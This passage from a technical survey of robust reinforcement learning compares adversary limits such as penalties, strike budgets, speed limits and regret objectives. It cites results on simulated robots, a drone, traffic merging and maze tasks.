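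A penalty can also describe noise that no ball contains, such as Gaussian sensor noise, which has no maximum size even though large errors are rare. *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2024) starts from such a noise distribution and penalizes the adversary for departing from it. The adversary draws 64 noisy readings and picks one at random, with weights proportional to exp(−Q/β), where Q is the value of the action the agent would take on seeing that reading. When β is near 0, the adversary almost always picks the worst of the 64, while a very large β gives ordinary noise.

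They trained with β = 4 and tested with values from 0 to 2,048. At test values of 4 or more, their policies matched or beat those from a rival method that trains the policy to respond smoothly to small changes in the readings. On Hopper, their policies fell behind at test values of 1 or less, which make the adversary stronger than the one in training. On HalfCheetah, training with β = 2,048 instead of 4 raised the return without disturbances but gave less protection against test adversaries with β of 24 or below.

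The 2025 successor, *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, limits the adversary with both a norm ball and a penalty. The starting distribution is uniform over the ball, so the adversary can never leave it, and the penalty controls how strongly the adversary favors the worst readings inside. The table compares one version of this method with soft actor-critic (SAC), the standard algorithm it builds on, and with alternating training against an adversary limited only by a ball. Each cell gives the undisturbed return followed by the lowest return across all the attacks.

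| Robot (ε) | SAC, no defense | Hard limit, alternating training | Penalty inside the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (0.15) | 10,985 / −51 | 7,487 / 1,823 | 5,881 / 3,584 |
| Hopper (0.075) | 3,199 / 2,979 | 3,359 / 3,198 | 3,228 / 2,986 |
| Walker2d (0.05) | 5,866 / 337 | 3,493 / 1,343 | 5,604 / 4,981 |
| Ant (0.15) | 6,583 / −1,953 | 6,351 / −354 | 6,719 / 2,757 |

The penalized adversary produces much better protection on three of the four robots, with a fraction of the training steps. On HalfCheetah it reduces the undisturbed return by nearly half, which is worthwhile only if the real sensors can be that far off. Hopper loses only 7 per cent without a defense, so a defense can't help much there.

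Some of these results don't isolate the effect of the limit's form, because most of the robust policies also used the smoothness method. Neither policy used it on Walker2d, so that comparison is the cleanest, but the smoothness method alone beat both there, reaching 5,180 under attack. The penalty also didn't always prevent excessive pessimism. On Ant, training only on disturbed readings ruined the policy, and an even mix of clean and disturbed readings generally worked well.

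Kim and Sreenath keep a hard limit on KL divergence and let β vary. Their network predicts β for each state and action, and a numerical search then adjusts it to satisfy the limit. A second KL limit restricts how far training can shift towards the simulators in which the current policy does worst. They argue against the simpler approach of taking the worst of m sampled next states, because its KL divergence is log m, or 4.2 for 64 samples, whatever limit the engineer intended.

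Kim and Sreenath tested the method on a simulated quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) carrying a load on a cable. Training covered loads up to 0.25 kilograms and cables up to 0.5 meters, and the hard test doubled both maximums and the range of random forces. Under training conditions, the average tracking error was 7.6 centimeters with the new method and 7.5 with ordinary training. In the hard test, the errors were 9.4 and 18.2 centimeters. The policy from ordinary training crashed in 40 per cent of episodes, and the one from the standard adversarial loop crashed in 25 per cent. The new policy did not crash in any of its 20 episodes, though a true crash rate of up to about 14 per cent would be compatible with that result.

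None of these experiments changes only the form of the limit, so they don't show whether a constraint or a penalty is better. The engineer's knowledge of the errors is a more useful guide, since a hard limit suits a known maximum error, such as a sensor's tolerance, and a penalty suits a known distribution of errors.

### Setting the budget from data

When the uncertainty comes from limited data, statistics can supply the budget. Suppose the agent has tried every action in every state n times and estimated the transition probabilities from the counts. With S states and A actions, the true probabilities lie within an L1 distance of

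$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\ln\frac{(2^{S}-2)\,S A}{\delta}}$$

of the estimates at every state and action, with probability at least 1 − δ. The factor 2^S − 2 counts the groups of next states whose combined probability the data might misjudge. The factor SA is there because the statement has to hold for all state–action pairs at once.

With 10 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, the radius is about 0.52 after 100 trials of each state-action pair (n = 100) and 0.17 after 1,000. At every step, the adversary can shift an amount of probability equal to half the radius, which is 26 per cent after 100 trials of each pair and about 8 per cent after 1,000 (40,000 trials in all). In the grid world, a 6.7 per cent chance of a fatal push was enough to keep the agent away from a path with ten exposed steps. It takes about 1,500 trials of each pair to bring the amount the adversary can shift below 6.7 per cent.

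The radius also grows with the number of states. With 100 states and 100 trials per pair, it is 1.25, which lets the adversary move 63 per cent of the probability. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russel, 2019) notes that the data must grow roughly with the square of the number of states to keep the same confidence. This is because each pair needs more trials and there are more pairs.

These sets are larger than they need to be to guarantee a policy's return. The engineer wants to know that the true return is very unlikely to fall below the calculated one. A set that contains the true probabilities ensures this, but the true return can also stay above the calculated one when the probabilities lie outside the set, if the errors in the estimates favor the agent. The L1 ball guards against errors in every direction, including these harmless ones. In 2010, Delage and Mannor proposed directly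 maximizing the return that a policy achieves with a chosen probability.

Petrik and Russel shrink the set by using the value function. If the ranking of the states from best to worst is known, the only errors that matter are those that overstate the combined probability of the best few. There are S − 1 such groups instead of 2^S − 2. Using that number in the formula reduces the radius at n = 100 from 0.52 to 0.42 with 10 states, and from 1.25 to 0.52 with 100 states. The difficulty is that the ranking usually comes from the same data. *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2018), an earlier version of this work, instead combines the data with prior knowledge to infer how plausible each set of transition probabilities is, then looks for the smallest set around the average that gives the required confidence.

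A tighter confidence interval can also shrink the disturbance, especially when an event is rare. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) bounds each transition probability separately with the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a proportion. It is tighter than the interval from Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores how rare the event is. Suppose a fall never happens in 1,000 trials of an action in the ten-state problem. If the intervals for all 400 transition probabilities must hold together with 95 per cent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality still allows a 7 per cent chance of falling, while the exact interval allows just under 1 per cent. In the grid world, the agent would stay at home if it planned for the 7 per cent chance, but could attempt the path with the tighter bound.

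These formulas cover only the error from having too few samples. A simulator can supply as many samples as needed, so the radius around its estimated probabilities shrinks towards zero even if the simulated friction is wrong. For a robot trained in simulation, the sample counts would have to come from the real robot.

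## Limiting how often and how fast the adversary can act

A limit on the size of disturbances still lets the adversary act at every step and reverse direction from one step to the next. Many real disturbances are infrequent or change slowly. For example, a warehouse floor has a few slippery patches, and a robot's payload weighs the same for the whole trip. An engineer who knows this can also limit the number of disturbances in a run, or how fast a disturbance changes.

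### A budget of strikes

Bertsimas and Sim introduced budgets of this kind to linear optimization in *The Price of Robustness* (2004). Suppose a constraint in a production plan has 100 uncertain coefficients. The most cautious approach guards against all 100 taking their worst values at once. Bertsimas and Sim instead let the planner choose a number Γ and guard against any Γ of them doing so. If the coefficients vary independently and symmetrically around their estimates, a Γ of about 24 keeps the chance of breaking the constraint below 1 per cent.

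If a robot has an independent 5 per cent chance of slipping at each step, it slips 2.5 times on average in a 50-step run, and 96 per cent of runs contain five slips or fewer. A rectangular set would let the adversary interfere at all 50 steps.

Mannor, Mebel and Xu brought the idea to sequential decisions in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012). Their adversary must follow the nominal transition probabilities except on at most k steps of a run, when it may choose others from the uncertainty set. Grand-Clément shows that the problem becomes solvable once the state includes a count of the strikes. Let v_j(s) be the best robust return from state s when the adversary has j strikes left, and let P̂ be the nominal table. Then

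$$v_j(s)=\max_a\ \min\Bigl\{\sum_{s'}\hat P(s,a,s')\bigl[r+\gamma v_j(s')\bigr],\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P_{sa}}\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\bigl[r+\gamma v_{j-1}(s')\bigr]\Bigr\}$$

where r is short for r(s, a, s′). In the first term the adversary saves its strike, and in the second it spends one. When j is 0, only the first term remains, which gives the ordinary Bellman equation. The enlarged problem has k + 1 copies of each state, and the usual repeated passes solve it.

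A strike budget makes a large difference in the bridge example. Without one, the adversary could strike at all three exposed steps of the bridge and all five of the detour. If it can strike only once per episode, the agent survives either route with probability 1 − ε. The bridge is then worth 20(1 − ε) − 10 and the detour 8(1 − ε), while staying put still earns 1. At ε = 0.4, the agent stayed put against the unlimited adversary, but now the detour guarantees 4.80. The next table shows where the agent changes its choice under different strike budgets.

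| Strikes allowed | ε at which the detour replaces the bridge | ε at which staying put replaces the detour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.087 | 0.646 |
| 3 | 0.059 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.074 | 0.405 |
| 5 or more | 0.094 | 0.340 |

When the adversary has fewer strikes, the agent always keeps attempting the task up to a higher ε, but it may leave the bridge at a lower ε. An adversary with three strikes can hit every exposed step of the bridge but only three of the five on the detour. This makes the detour look better than it does against an unlimited adversary, so the agent switches to it sooner as ε rises.

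The agent also needs to know how many strikes remain. Suppose it makes two trips, a failure ends only the current trip, and the adversary has one strike to use across both, with ε = 0.2. The agent should take the bridge first. If the adversary strikes on that trip, the trip is worth 6, and the agent can then safely cross the bridge again for 10. If the adversary waits, the first trip is worth 10, and the agent should take the detour on the second, which is worth 6.4 under a strike. This plan guarantees 16, whereas starting with the detour guarantees 14.4.

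However, the agent still gets across in four out of five strikes, and it then has no evidence that the adversary has used its strike. Grand-Clément raises this difficulty for the model in general, since an agent that observes only states may be unable to tell whether the adversary has interfered. The agent can be sure of interference when something happens that the nominal probabilities rule out, such as a fall from a perfectly safe bridge.

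In 2016, Mannor, Mebel and Xu generalized the strike counter to *k-rectangular* sets, in which the adversary's past choices may restrict its options in the remaining states. A set is k-rectangular if, for any group of remaining states, those past choices can leave at most k different collections of options. A rectangular set has k = 1 because past choices restrict nothing. A budget of K strikes gives k = K + 1, one collection for each possible number of strikes left. The agent can then plan over pairs of a state and a label for the remaining options, which multiplies the number of states by at most k.

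This works well only when k is small. For example, a robot might work at one of ten sites, each with its own rectangular set. Its observations could rule out any combination of sites except all ten, so there are up to 1,023 possible labels. The method also requires the agent to observe the transition probabilities that the adversary used, and it assumes that a run has a fixed length and never revisits a state. Grand-Clément considers it unclear how to extend the model to infinite runs.

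### Linking choices across actions and states

The rectangular sets described so far are *sa-rectangular*, meaning that the adversary chooses separately for every state and action, in effect seeing the agent's action before responding. In an *s-rectangular* set, the adversary still chooses separately at each state, but must choose the transition probabilities for all of that state's actions together. Ou and Bi (2024), in *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, describe this as a weaker adversary that commits before seeing the action, and note that it generally leads to less conservative policies.

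The three-state example shows this difference when p can be anywhere between 0.4 and 1. Tossing a coin to choose the action guarantees 2.37 because the same p applies to both actions. An adversary that sees the action first can use p = 0.4 against the first action and p = 1 against the second. The coin toss then guarantees only 0.95, and the best guarantee drops to 1.89, which comes from always taking the first action.

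Factor-based sets, or *r-rectangular* sets, also link different states. In the model of Goyal and Grand-Clement, all transition probabilities are mixtures of the same r factors:

$$P(s,a,s')=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u_i(s,a)\,w_i(s')$$

The weights uᵢ are known, and the adversary picks each factor wᵢ, a probability distribution over next states, from that factor's own set. For example, one factor could describe where a robot ends up on a dry floor and another where it ends up on a wet floor. The weights would then describe how wet each location is. If the adversary makes wet floors more slippery, it does so at every location.

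Goyal and Grand-Clément presented this model as tractable and less conservative than rectangular sets. In his 2026 notes, Grand-Clément qualifies both claims. The problem is tractable if the reward for an action does not depend on the next state. Without that condition, finding the worst case for a single policy is NP-hard, even with one factor.

When the condition holds, linking the states does not restrain the adversary. The adversary does the most harm by choosing each factor wᵢ to minimize the sum of wᵢ(s′)v(s′) over the next states, which favors states of low value. Because the weights on the factors are never negative, the same choice is worst for every state and action. The adversary would therefore gain nothing by choosing separately for each state and action, and each policy has the same worst-case return as over the smallest sa-rectangular set that contains the factor-based one.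 The gains that Goyal and Grand-Clement measured over an s-rectangular set must therefore come from the particular transition probabilities that each set allowed, not from the link between states.

Sets without any such structure are harder still. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* that finding even a near-optimal policy can be NP-hard when the set is a short list of possible environments. This is true even though finding a given policy's worst case only requires evaluating it in each environment.

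They also show that gradient descent can get stuck even with only two environments, three states and two actions. In their example, always taking the first action has a worst-case cost of 0.1, and always taking the second has a worst-case cost of 0.505. If training starts from the worse policy and uses small steps, it stays near that policy because every small change makes the worst case worse. Earlier papers, including one led by Kitamura, had claimed that gradient descent would find the best policy in such problems. Gradient descent does find it for sa-rectangular sets, and for factor-based sets when the cost of an action doesn't depend on the next state. The question is still open for s-rectangular sets.

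*Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda, 2026) cites a recent gradient method with convergence guarantees for non-rectangular sets. Given the hardness result, no such method can quickly find near-optimal policies for every list of environments unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe.

### Limiting the speed of change

The time-constrained model of Zouitine and colleagues addresses the pendulum whose mass and length jump around from step to step. It collects the uncertain physical parameters in a vector ψ and lets the adversary change this vector by at most L per step:

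$$\|\psi_{t+1}-\psi_t\|\le L$$

With L = 0 the parameters stay constant, and with a very large L the adversary can again choose any mass and length at every step. Intermediate values can represent gradual changes, such as a rod wearing down or traffic building up across a town.

What the adversary can do next now depends on the current parameters. As with the strike counter, the solution is to add this information to the state:

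$$v(s,\psi)=\max_a\ \min_{\|b\|\le L}\ \Bigl\{r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'\sim p_{\psi+b}(s,a)}\bigl[v(s',\psi+b)\bigr]\Bigr\}$$

Here b is the adversary's change to the parameters. The new vector ψ + b determines the probabilities of the next state, and the adversary's next change starts from that vector. Zouitine and colleagues prove that applying the equation repeatedly converges to a single solution, as it does for the ordinary robust equation.

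The equation assumes that the agent can observe ψ, but a robot can seldom measure its own friction or mass directly. Zouitine and colleagues therefore test three variants. In Oracle-TC, the policy receives ψ along with the state. Stacked-TC replaces ψ with the previous state and action, from which the agent can partly infer how the robot is responding. In plain TC, the policy receives only the current state. Only Oracle-TC is guaranteed to converge.

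For the other two variants, Zouitine and colleagues prove a limit on how far a policy's robust return can drift over time, but the limit is loose. Suppose γ is 0.99, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and do not drift, and the transition probabilities move by an L1 distance of 0.001 per step. The permitted drift grows by 9.9 per step and after 11 steps exceeds 100, the largest possible return.

### How the slow adversary performed

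Zouitine and colleagues added the speed limit to RARL, the standard adversarial training loop of Pinto and colleagues, and to M2TD3, which extends TD3 to train against the worst parameters. They used five robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator (Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Humanoid), each with three uncertain parameters scaled to run from 0 to 1. The scores are averages over ten random starts, with five million training steps each. The limit L was 0.001 per step, so moving one parameter across its range takes at least 1,000 steps, the usual maximum length of an episode in these tasks.

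For the slow worst case, a new adversary with the same speed limit was trained for five million steps against each finished policy. In the static tests, each policy ran for five episodes at each of 1,000 parameter combinations, with the parameters fixed during each episode. The static worst case is the result at the worst combination, and the static average is the mean over all of them. Scores are scaled for each robot so that ordinary TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1, then averaged over the five robots.

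| Training method | Slow worst case | Static worst case | Static average |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| M2TD3, agent sees ψ | 1.39 | 1.31 | 1.40 |
| TC-M2TD3 | 2.90 | 1.02 | 2.91 |
| Stacked-TC-M2TD3 | 2.10 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Oracle-TC-M2TD3 | 3.07 | 0.39 | 3.12 |
| TC-RARL | 1.46 | 0.92 | 1.53 |
| Domain randomization | 1.47 | 0.52 | 1.68 |

On these averages, TC-M2TD3 does much better than M2TD3 under slow changes and across the static environments, and no worse in the static worst case. This supports the claim that M2TD3's unrestricted adversary makes its policies too cautious. The two methods that see ψ give a cleaner comparison because they differ only in the speed of the training adversary. Slowing the adversary raises the score in the slow worst case from 1.39 to 3.07, but lowers the score in the static worst case from 1.31 to 0.39.

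A score of 2.9 means that the method improved on TD3 by 2.9 times as much as M2TD3 did, not that its return was 2.9 times as high. Scores can therefore be very large on robots where M2TD3 improved little. In the slow worst case, TC-M2TD3 beat M2TD3 on all five robots, scoring 5.16 on Hopper, 4.02 on Humanoid and between 1.38 and 2.42 on the other three.

The average of 1.02 in the static worst case also obscures a failure on Ant. TC-M2TD3 scored −0.06 there, so it protected the robot no better than ordinary training, while M2TD3 scored 1. On the other four robots, TC-M2TD3 scored between 1.19 and 1.49, although its Humanoid result varied widely between random starts.

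On Ant, domain randomization, which draws the parameters at random and trains for the average return, scored 1.58, 0.06 and 1.65 in the three tests, close to TC-M2TD3's 1.52, −0.06 and 1.60. The slow adversary may therefore have done little more for Ant than vary the parameters, perhaps because it seldom reached the worst combination before an episode ended. TC-RARL also scored about the same as domain randomization under slow changes and in the static average, but better in the static worst case.

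Extra information did not reliably help either. Stacked-TC-M2TD3 receives more information than TC-M2TD3, but its average was lower in all three tests. Much of the gap comes from Humanoid, where Stacked-TC-M2TD3 did worse than ordinary TD3.

### Slow attacks on observations and actions

A speed limit can also apply to an adversary that disturbs sensors or motors. In *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (2023), Liang and colleagues call a disturbance temporally coupled if it must stay both within its usual norm ball and close to its value at the previous step. Suppose an error in a sensor reading can be at most 0.15 in either direction and change by at most 0.03 per step. The adversary then needs ten steps to turn the largest positive error into the largest negative one, like a sensor drifting out of calibration. With only the norm ball, the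 adversary could flip the error at every step.

Their method, GRAD, trains the agent against a population of adversaries that disturb both observations and actions in this way. Zouitine and colleagues note that GRAD's disturbances stay around a nominal environment, while their own adversary moves within a larger uncertainty set.

If the adversary's best attack is computed exactly, a speed limit can only weaken it, because a fast adversary can also move slowly. A learned adversary, however, may never try slow attacks. If it reverses the force on a heavy robot at every step, the robot's inertia largely cancels the effect, but a steady push in one direction builds up speed. An agent trained only against rapid reversals may be unprepared for the steady push, even though both attacks use forces of the same size.

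### One choice per episode

In the limiting case L = 0, the adversary chooses the parameters once and keeps them for the whole episode, so the agent can benefit from remembering what has happened. Grand-Clément demonstrates this with a version of the three-state example in which p is either 0 or 1, so one action always leads to the good state and the other to the bad one. If the adversary can choose again on every visit to the starting state, the agent can guarantee at most 2.37, which it gets by tossing a coin each time. If the adversary has to choose once, the agent can toss a coin on the first visit, see where it ends up, and take the right action from then on. With γ = 0.9, this guarantees 4.29 out of a possible 4.74.

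A policy that depends only on the current state cannot use this. Past transitions don't help against an adversary that can change p at every step, because they can't be used to predict its next choice. Adversarial training may therefore produce over-cautious policies partly because the agent has no memory, as well as because the adversary has too much freedom.

Keeping the environment fixed for a whole episode makes the agent's task easier but makes a robust policy harder to compute. Kitamura and colleagues prove that the computation is hard when the fixed environment can be any one from a list. Grand-Clément remarks that the theory becomes simpler, perhaps surprisingly, when the adversary sees the current state and can choose again at every step, because the problem then reduces to a rectangular one.

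### If the real adversary is fast

By the same reduction, if an engineer assumes that changes are slow and they are not, the real disturbance can change as freely as the rectangular adversary, and the guarantee from training against a slow adversary no longer applies.

The bridge example shows how much the agent can lose when the adversary strikes more often than the engineer assumed. If the engineer assumes one strike per episode with ε = 0.16, the agent takes the bridge, which should be worth at least 6.80. If the adversary strikes at every exposed step instead, the bridge is worth 1.85, while the detour would have been worth 3.35. With ε = 0.6, the agent takes the detour, which should be worth at least 3.20. Repeated strikes reduce this to 0.08, less than the 1 it could have earned by staying put.

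Zouitine and colleagues tested their policies on faster changes by moving the parameters at random by up to 0.1 per step, 100 times the limit used in training. Their policies consistently beat those from the standard methods. This is good evidence that training against slow changes does not make a policy fragile to rapid noise. But the changes were random, not timed for the moments when the robot is vulnerable, so we can infer little from this result about a fast and deliberate attack.

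They also give a theoretical reason why a speed limit should not rule out the solutions of the original robust problem. With a rectangular set, the worst adversary can use one fixed table of transition probabilities, which satisfies any speed limit. But this table may use the probabilities for a heavy pendulum in one state and a light one in another. No single mass and length produces such a table, so an adversary that can only change the mass and length slowly cannot reproduce it. The result on Ant is another reason not to assume that training against a slow adversary preserves worst-case protection.

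The right limit therefore depends on the cause of the disturbance. Payloads and joint wear change slowly, gusts of wind change quickly, and someone tampering with a sensor can change its readings abruptly. A robot may face several of these at once. The time-constrained equation still works if each parameter has its own maximum change per step, so an engineer can hold the payload nearly constant while letting the wind change freely.

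## Rewarding the adversary for hard but solvable tasks

Limits on the size, number and speed of disturbances restrict what the adversary can do but do not change its goal. A zero-sum adversary still does best by making the task impossible if the limits allow it. Another approach is to change the adversary's objective so that it gains nothing from doing so.

Most methods of this kind use *regret*, the gap between the best return achievable in an environment and the agent's return there. Even the best policy does badly in an impossible environment, so the agent's regret is low.

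### Three environments

Suppose the adversary can choose one of three environments for the agent to train in.

| Environment | Best achievable return | Agent's return | Zero-sum adversary's reward | Agent's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 9 | −9 | 1 |
| Hard but solvable | 8 | 2 | −2 | 6 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zero-sum adversary chooses the impossible environment, where the agent has nothing to learn, while an adversary rewarded for the agent's regret chooses the hard one. If training then raises the agent's return in the hard environment from 2 to 7.5, its regret there falls to 0.5, and the regret-based adversary gets a higher reward by switching to the easy environment.

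Regret also gives a way to choose between policies. The *minimax regret* rule, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Suppose the adversary in the bridge example can set ε anywhere between 0 and 0.4. The next table compares each option with the best of the three at the same ε.

| Policy | Regret at ε = 0 | Regret at ε = 0.2 | Regret at ε = 0.4 | Largest regret | Worst-case return |
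|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 0 | 2.38 | 6.68 | 6.68 | −5.68 |
| Detour | 2 | 0 | 0.38 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Staying put | 9 | 1.62 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

Under the robust objective, the agent stays put because that has the best worst-case return. Under minimax regret, it takes the detour. It would do so even if the adversary could make failure certain, because the detour would then earn 0, only 1 less than staying put, and the detour's largest regret would still be 2. An oversized budget therefore doesn't stop the minimax-regret agent from attempting the task. However, its guarantee is weaker, since the detour can earn as little as 0.62 at ε = 0.4.

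*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) proves a more general result. It assumes that every return is either a success or a failure, and that the gap between the two is wider than the spread within either. If some policy succeeds at every solvable task, minimax regret picks a policy that does so. Such a policy's regret is always smaller than the gap, whereas failing a solvable task gives a regret of at least the gap.

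Worst-case return doesn't have this property. In one of their examples, one policy earns 0 in both of two environments, and another earns 100 in one and −1 in the other. Maximizing worst-case return selects the first policy, even though it never succeeds. Maximizing average return can also select the wrong policy. In another example, a policy that scores 75 in all five environments succeeds everywhere, but it has a lower average than policies that score 100 in four and 0 in the fifth.

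### Estimating regret with a second agent

The best achievable return is usually unknown, so these methods estimate it. PAIRED (Dennis et al.) does this by training a second agent, the *antagonist*, in the same environments as the main agent. In each round, the adversary builds an environment and both agents attempt it several times. The regret estimate is the antagonist's best return minus the main agent's average return. Training pushes the adversary and the antagonist to raise this estimate and the main agent to lower it.

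This objective can also favor easier tasks early on. In the maze experiments, an agent that reaches the goal in M steps, with a limit of T, earns 1 − 0.9M/T. With a limit of 250 steps, reaching a goal 25 steps away earns 0.91 and reaching one 200 steps away earns 0.28. If the antagonist can reach both goals and the main agent can reach neither, the nearer goal produces more regret. The adversary therefore gains most from the easiest task that the main agent can't yet do, and the tasks become harder as the main agent improves.

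The adversary in these experiments placed the agent, the goal and up to 50 blocks on a grid. Dennis and colleagues then tested the agents in hand-designed mazes, with five random starts and ten trials each. In a labyrinth, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40 per cent of trials, agents trained with a zero-sum adversary in 10 per cent, and agents trained with domain randomization in none. In the hardest maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18 per cent of trials and the other agents in none.

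A test on Hopper is closer to the robot experiments in earlier sections. The adversary added forces at the robot's joints, and its limit rose from 10 to 100 per cent of the agent's strength over the first 300 iterations. Training collapsed once the zero-sum adversary reached full strength, and the agent's reward fell to zero and stayed there. The PAIRED agent kept learning and afterwards coped better with changes to the robot. However, both adversaries observed only the time step, so they couldn't time their forces to a stumble, as the adversary of Pinto and colleagues could.

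### A weight between harm and solvability

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, put the zero-sum and regret objectives on one scale. Their adversary maximizes

$$\alpha\,(-R)+(1-\alpha)\,V^*$$

where R is the agent's return and V* is the best return that any policy could earn against the adversary's current behavior. The *regret weight* α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1, this is the usual zero-sum adversary. At α = 0.5, the objective is half the regret, so the adversary makes the same choices as a regret-maximizing one. At α = 0, the adversary ignores the agent and creates the most favorable conditions it can.

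A rearrangement shows why 0.5 is a turning point:

$$\alpha\,(-R)+(1-\alpha)\,V^*=\alpha\,(V^*-R)+(1-2\alpha)\,V^*$$

The first term on the right is regret. The second term rewards the adversary for lowering the best achievable return when α is above 0.5 and for raising it when α is below 0.5.

In the example with three environments, the adversary initially chooses the hard one for any α between 0.22 and 0.80. If the agent then improves until it earns 10 in the easy environment and 7 in the hard one, this range shrinks to 0.40–0.53. An adversary with α = 0.6 would therefore start with the hard environment but switch to the impossible one as the agent approached mastery.

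Huang and colleagues estimate V* with an *oracle agent*, which trains in the adversary's current environment until it stops improving. In each round, they run the agent and the oracle against the adversary, update the agent and then the adversary, and train the oracle against the new adversary.

### Anticipating the adversary's response

They also change how the agent learns. In a *Stackelberg game*, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and the other, the follower, responds. Huang and colleagues make the agent the leader because its policy is settled before it meets the conditions of the real world. If θ stands for the agent's parameters, ψ for the adversary's and f for the agent's return, the leader follows the gradient

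$$\frac{df}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}+\frac{d\psi}{d\theta}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\psi}$$

Ordinary training uses only the first term, which treats the adversary as fixed. The second term accounts for how the adversary will respond when the agent's policy changes.

In a small example, an agent picks a speed θ and an adversary picks a push ψ. The agent's return is θ − θψ, and the adversary maximizes θψ − ψ²/2, the harm it does minus a penalty for effort. The adversary's best push equals the agent's speed. If the agent treats the push as fixed, training settles at a speed of 1 and a return of 0. If the agent anticipates that a higher speed leads to a harder push, training settles at a speed of 0.5 and a return of 0.25.

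The drawback is that computing dψ/dθ requires the second derivatives of the adversary's objective, and their number grows with the square of the number of parameters. A network with 10,000 parameters has 100 million of them. Huang and colleagues used small networks and left more efficient methods to future work.

An engineer can set α by hand or let the algorithm adjust it. To adjust α, the algorithm computes two gradients for the adversary: g₁, which lowers the agent's return fastest, and g₂, which raises the oracle's return fastest. It then picks the α that minimizes the length of αg₁ + (1 − α)g₂ and smooths the result over time. If the gradients are perpendicular with lengths 3 and 1, α is 0.1, and a step along the combined gradient improves both objectives at the same rate. If the agent becomes as good as the oracle, the gradients are equal and opposite, and α is 0.5.

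### Merging traffic and delayed engines

Huang and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. For each method, they trained five policies from different random starts and ran each policy for 48 episodes. In the first task, a car has to merge onto a highway from a ramp, and the adversary controls how aggressively another car accelerates in the middle lane.

The zero-sum adversary soon learned to block the lane before the agent's car could enter it. After about 20 iterations, the agent's reward had fallen to the lowest possible level, and the agent learned only to drive into the end of the ramp. With α = 0.5, the agent learned to enter the middle lane and then move immediately to the leftmost lane, away from the other car. When the other car's aggressiveness varied from 0 to 10, this agent earned much more than the zero-sum agent and more than an agent trained without an adversary. Both the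 adversary's objective and the agent's learning algorithm differed in this comparison, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

The second task, LunarLander, gives a cleaner test of the objective. The agent lands a simulated spacecraft by firing one of three engines or none, and the adversary delays the agent's commands by 0 to 10 steps. Huang and colleagues trained policies with five values of α, using the same learning algorithm for all, and tested each policy with a fixed delay.

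| Regret weight α | Result with delayed commands |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fragile |
| 0.4 and 0.5 | Robust |
| 0.6 and 1.0 | Over-conservative |
| Set automatically | About as good as 0.4 and 0.5 |

They report delays of only 0 to 4 steps because every method did badly beyond that. The change between 0.5 and 0.6 fits the algebra, since an adversary above 0.5 still gains by making the task less solvable. But the experiment covers one task and no weights between 0 and 0.4, so the useful range may extend lower. With α fixed at 0.5, the leader's gradient also gave steadier training and more consistent results than ordinary alternating updates, so the objective alone doesn't explain the method's stability.

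### Regret as a defense against false observations

*Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024) defines regret differently, as the return a policy loses when an adversary attacks its observations. A car that never moves may have no regret in this sense, even though a better policy could earn far more. Minimizing this kind of regret can therefore make a policy over-conservative, and Belaire and colleagues acknowledge that it can lower performance when there is no attack.

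Computing the loss over a whole run would require a search over all possible attackers, so they add up a simpler quantity at each step. If the agent observes z and takes action a, the step's regret is

$$R(z,a)-\min_{s\in N(z)}R(s,a)$$

where N(z) contains every state that the adversary could have disguised as z. A policy with a low total avoids situations where a small misreading makes an action much worse. For example, a car leaves extra room around other vehicles in case they are closer than they appear. To reduce unnecessary caution, one version of the method also learns when to take the action with the highest ordinary value instead.

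The next table gives average scores over 50 random seeds in a simulated highway task. PPO is a standard learning algorithm, RADIAL trains the policy to respond consistently to similar observations, and WocaR improves the worst-case return. RAD-PPO adds the regret measure to PPO.

| Method | No attack | Learned attack | Gradient-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 22.80 | 13.63 | 15.21 |
| RADIAL | 28.55 | 2.42 | 14.97 |
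| WocaR | 21.49 | 6.15 | 6.19 |
| RAD-PPO | 21.01 | 20.59 | 20.02 |

When undisturbed, RAD-PPO scores 8 per cent lower than PPO, but its score drops very little under attack. Its advantage is smaller on some simulated robots, such as Walker2d, where RAD-PPO scored 3,922 and RADIAL scored 3,895 under an attack that tries to change the agent's actions as much as possible.

In another highway test, the attacker chose when to strike. Only 5 per cent of its attempts changed RADIAL's action, but RADIAL's score fell from about 22 to 4.16. RAD-CHT, a regret-based method that trains against a series of increasingly capable adversaries, scored 20.1 even though 60 per cent of the attempts changed its action. These frequent wrong actions did little harm because RAD-CHT stayed in situations where a mistake had milder consequences.

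The simpler measure works less well when rewards are sparse. In the video game Pong, most actions earn the same immediate reward, so the one-step difference gives the agent little information. Under the learned attack, a version based on value learning scored 14.0, lower than WocaR's 18.7, though RAD-PPO scored 20.1.

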